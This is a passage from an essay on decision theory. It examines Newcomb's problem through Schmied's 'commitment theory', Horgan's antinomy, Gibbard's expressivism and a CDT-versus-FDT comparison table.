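If the two sides are working on different projects, they could avoid the conflict over the word by using different names. Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that much of academics' lack of interest in the theories developed on LessWrong comes from a semantic disagreement. In his view, the two groups disagree about what the project of decision theory is, which affects the questions they find interesting and what they mean by words such as "right".

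Schmied proposes letting academics keep the name "decision theory" and calling the other project "commitment theory". The proposal starts from a point both groups accept: a person who would gain by binding herself before a forecast should do so. She will not foresee every such situation, so Schmied suggests that, as soon as possible, she commit to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied calls this the great commitment. From then on, she does whatever her earlier self would have chosen to bind her to do.

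According to Schmied, commitment theory gives the same concrete recommendations as FDT, even in the Bomb case. The two theories differ in which choice they call rational. In Parfit's traveller case, an FDT agent who is safely in the city pays the driver and considers this rational. A commitment theorist also pays, because she cannot bring herself to betray her past self, but she thinks that keeping the 1,000 dollars would be the rational choice.

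The advice therefore stays the same under the new name, and much of the formal work on updateless theories is still useful as research into which situations the great commitment covers. Anyone who adopts the name gives up the claim that a choice can in some sense change what has already happened, and the claim that choices such as leaving 1,000 dollars behind are rational. Supporters of FDT would be leaving the word "rational" to CDT. They would care about losing it, since Yudkowsky and Soares present their rule as "the normative principle for action" and call it a theory of instrumental rationality.

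They would also lose some of the theory's scope. FDT's advice applies even to a woman who has never thought about commitments before she faces the boxes. Commitment theory gives her no reason to take just one box unless a commitment she never made can bind her.

The argument for making the commitment has a similar limit. A causal theorist has good reason to commit to one-boxing in games where the predictor hasn't yet made its prediction, but not in games where it already has. By her own standard, she should make a narrower commitment than the one that matches FDT. Schmied answers that nobody has been predicting people's earlier selves closely enough for this to matter. That is probably true of everyday life, but the dispute has always been about hypothetical predictors.

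Schmied does not prefer this way of presenting the theory, and thinks it fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions. Its appeal is practical, since a causal theorist who makes the commitment will act as her opponents do, even if she never agrees with them about which acts are rational.

In a comment on Schmied's essay, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran says he thinks that CDT and FDT are both right but answer different questions. CDT is about which act is rational, and FDT is about which procedure for deciding is rational. In his view, Newcomb's problem shows that the rational procedure does not always produce the rational act, though people naturally assume it does. He compares this conflict to the one in ethics between judging each act by its own consequences and judging it by the consequences of a general rule.

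This clearly describes how the theories are related. But the sisters would still have to decide whether to perform the rational act or the act that the rational procedure produces.

### Horgan's stalemate

Perhaps the problem has no answer. In *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, Maitzen and Wilson call this kind of reply "no-box." Some no-boxers think the problem contains too little to determine a solution, and others think it contains so much that it supports two incompatible solutions. Maitzen and Wilson take the first view. They argue that the circumstances supposed to define the problem lead to a regress, so nobody has succeeded in setting it up.

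Terry Horgan came to think that Newcomb's problem supports both solutions. He had earlier defended one-boxing, beginning with *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (Horgan, 1981). According to *Against Newcomb* (Coelho, 2025), Horgan's early argument relies on David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Lewis held that such claims are vague. People usually make them precise by leaving the past alone and following the effects of the change, as in "if the match hadn't been struck, it wouldn't have lit". In special contexts, they use a backtracking reading, reasoning from the change back to what must have come before it, as in "if the match hadn't lit, it wouldn't have been struck".

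Suppose a chooser facing a perfect predictor is about to take only the opaque box, which is full. If she took both boxes, she would get 1,001,000 dollars on the usual reading and 1,000 on the backtracking reading.

Coelho quotes two arguments from Horgan's *Essays on Paradoxes* about what is in the chooser's power when the predictor is perfect, one for each side:

- **For two boxes.** The box is already full or already empty. If it is full, she has the power to get 1,001,000 dollars or 1,000,000. If it is empty, she has the power to get 1,000 dollars or nothing. In both cases, taking both boxes gets her the better outcome.
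- **For one box.** She knows that the forecast will match her choice, and she knows this without knowing what she will choose. So she does not have the power to make the forecast wrong. She has the power to take both boxes and get 1,000 dollars, or to take one and get 1,000,000.

To break the tie, somebody has to show which reading a chooser should use. Each side can give a reason, but that reason already assumes the verdict it is meant to support. A two-boxer can say that the chooser should keep the past fixed because an act matters only through its effects, but a one-boxer denies this. A one-boxer can say that the chooser should keep the predictor's accuracy fixed because she knows how accurate it is, but a two-boxer denies that this knowledge bears on the choice.

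English usage does not decide between the definitions either. *Two-boxing is irrational* considers what would follow if people were never allowed to use the backtracking reading. One of these two sentences would then be false: "if I were to one-box, the predictor would have predicted it" and "if I were to two-box, the predictor would have predicted it". Because the prediction is already fixed, the false one would be the sentence about the act the chooser will not perform, even if the predictor is never in fact wrong. The paper doubts that English works like this. But even if people often use the backtracking reading, it does not follow that a chooser should rely on it.

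In a later essay, Horgan drops the counterfactuals and relies on what he calls act-independent knowledge, which the chooser has without relying on any evidence about which act she will perform. If she knows in this way that the forecast is very likely to be right, he argues, she may rationally disregard the cases in which it is wrong. He could not show that she *must* disregard them. He concludes that Newcomb's problem is a "deep antinomy of practical reason", a conflict between two genuine principles of rationality, maximising expected utility and taking the dominant act.

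Coelho objects that no chooser can know that she will act as predicted, because she would have to know what the prediction was and what she will do, and knowing what she will do depends on evidence about her act. But people can know that two things match without knowing what either is like. If a locksmith copies keys correctly 99 times in 100, a customer given a sealed envelope containing the original and the copy can be almost certain that they match, although she has seen neither.

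Coelho allows that the chooser might know the forecast will match her act because some mechanism links the two, but thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the mechanism bypasses her deliberation, she has no decision to make. If her deliberation can still affect what she does, she cannot be sure in advance that the forecast will match. The second claim does not follow if the predictor is good at foreseeing how people deliberate. Its record may consist entirely of people who thought hard about the same payoffs.

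Horgan's conclusion is harder to reject than the view that the problem is badly formed, because it explains why each argument seems convincing by itself. It is still a disputed claim about rationality, because a committed two-boxer thinks one of the two principles gives bad advice here, and a committed one-boxer thinks the other does. If Horgan is right, the sisters learn that both answers have a real claim to be rational, but they still don't know which one to put on the form.

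### Rationality as a question of what to do

Allan Gibbard, who had defended two-boxing with William Harper, later gave an account of "rational" that makes the sisters' question the central one. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he proposed that to call an act rational is to express acceptance of norms that permit it. On this view, a woman who says that one-boxing is rational is expressing her acceptance of such norms, not describing a property of the act. She isn't reporting a fact about her own mind either, just as someone who says "it's raining" expresses a belief but is talking about the weather. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard explained such judgements in terms of plans. If she concludes that one-boxing is the thing to do, she is planning to take one box if she is ever in that situation. She can make such plans even for situations she will never face, including other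 people's.

On this account, the sisters disagree because they have incompatible plans for the same situation, not because one defines "rational" as rational-F and the other as rational-C. They would disagree just as much if they used the same definition and one of them had decided not to follow it. Two people who use different definitions but would both tick "one box" agree about this choice.

The account also explains why someone can accept a proof from a definition and still be undecided. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that if we define "good" as, for example, "pleasant", a person who knows that something is pleasant can still sensibly ask whether it is good. Defining "rational" leaves a similar question open, since a one-boxer can check a proof that taking both boxes is rational-C and still wonder whether to do what is rational-C. By contrast, nobody who understands the words can know that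 a figure has three straight sides and wonder whether it is a triangle. Gibbard's explanation is that a person wondering what to do is undecided, and describing the options does not make the decision for them.

Moore's argument is weaker as an objection to definitions in general. Before 1936, a mathematician could sensibly have asked whether Turing's machines captured everything that people can calculate by a fixed method, because nobody had yet seen his analysis. The definition turned out to be a good one. Somebody might similarly come up with a definition of "rational" so convincing that people stop asking whether to follow it, though none of the current definitions has had that effect on its opponents.

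### What is left for a proof to establish

The critic in the 2018 exchange could accept Gibbard's account and use it against the decision theorists. If "one-boxing is rational" expresses a plan, there seems to be no fact for a proof to establish. Someone who claims to have proved that one-boxing is rational has shown at most that it is rational-F.

This reply is right about proofs that start from a definition alone. But Gibbard's account leaves proofs a different task, which is to show that certain opinions do not fit together. He represents an opinion as a set of pairs (*w*, *n*), where *w* is a complete way the world might be and *n* is a complete system of norms. An ordinary factual belief rules out some of the worlds, and a judgement about what is rational rules out some combinations of worlds and norms. An argument is valid if every pair that fits the premises also fits the conclusion.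 For example:

1. In Newcomb's problem, the choice has no causal effect on what is in the boxes.
2. It is irrational not to take a dominant act when the choice has no causal effect on the state of the world.
3. So it is irrational to take only one box.

The first premise rules out worlds in which the choice affects the contents. The second rules out norms that permit anyone to pass up a dominant act when the choice does not affect the contents. No remaining pair of world and norm permits one-boxing, so nobody can consistently accept both premises and reject the conclusion. The proof does not show that anybody has to accept the second premise, and a one-boxer will reject it.

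Many philosophers reject Gibbard's account and think there are facts, independent of anyone's plans, about what people have reason to do. They would still need a premise like the second one before they could use a theorem to work out how the sisters should fill in the form. They would regard that premise as true or false, while Gibbard regards accepting it as part of deciding how to live. On either view, the premise doesn't follow from a definition that the other side is free to refuse.

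### How to report what has been settled

The two sides can report their results without first agreeing on who gets to use the word "rational". Yudkowsky claims that a causal theorist would wish to be like Gloria, but he does not call CDT irrational because he has not given that word a clear meaning. He points out that a mistake in a claim like his would be much easier to expose than a mistake in the claim that somebody is irrational.

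A full report needs the definition, the theorem that someone has proved from it, the role statements that its supporters give up, and the practical choice that still divides the parties. For the two theories in the last section, it might look like this:

| | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The agent performs the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value | The agent performs the act that would be the best output of her decision function |
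| Theorem | No agent does better in action-determined problems, if she knows the effects of her acts and nobody has designed the problem against her | No general theorem, because "fair problem" has no exact definition. Modal UDT, a related theory, gets the best available outcome under Fallenstein's conditions |
| Role statement given up | More knowledge does not hurt a rational agent, in problems where someone predicts what she will do | A rational agent does not knowingly take the worse option, in the usual sense of "worse" |
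| Choice that divides them | Take both boxes once the forecast is made | Take one box once the forecast is made |

The definition has to include its supposition rule and its problem class, because a theorem can fail when either changes. The theorem should not use the word "rational" unless the definition has replaced the word's ordinary meaning. Otherwise, readers may think the theorem proves more than it does. Supporters of a definition should themselves name the role statements they give up, since they know best which ones they would defend.

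The practical choice needs the most careful description, because the parties often disagree about less than they think. If the sisters had heard about the game before the forecast, both would have wanted to commit to one box. If the predictor filled the box only after watching them fill in the form, both would tick "one box". They disagree only because the predictor has already acted and they did not commit in time. Even then, they agree that the form cannot change what is in the box and that people who tick "one box" usually find a million dollars there. The sister who wants both boxes thinks that ticking "one box" would cost them 1,000 dollars. The other expects it to win them 979,000 dollars more on average. Each can check the other's arithmetic.
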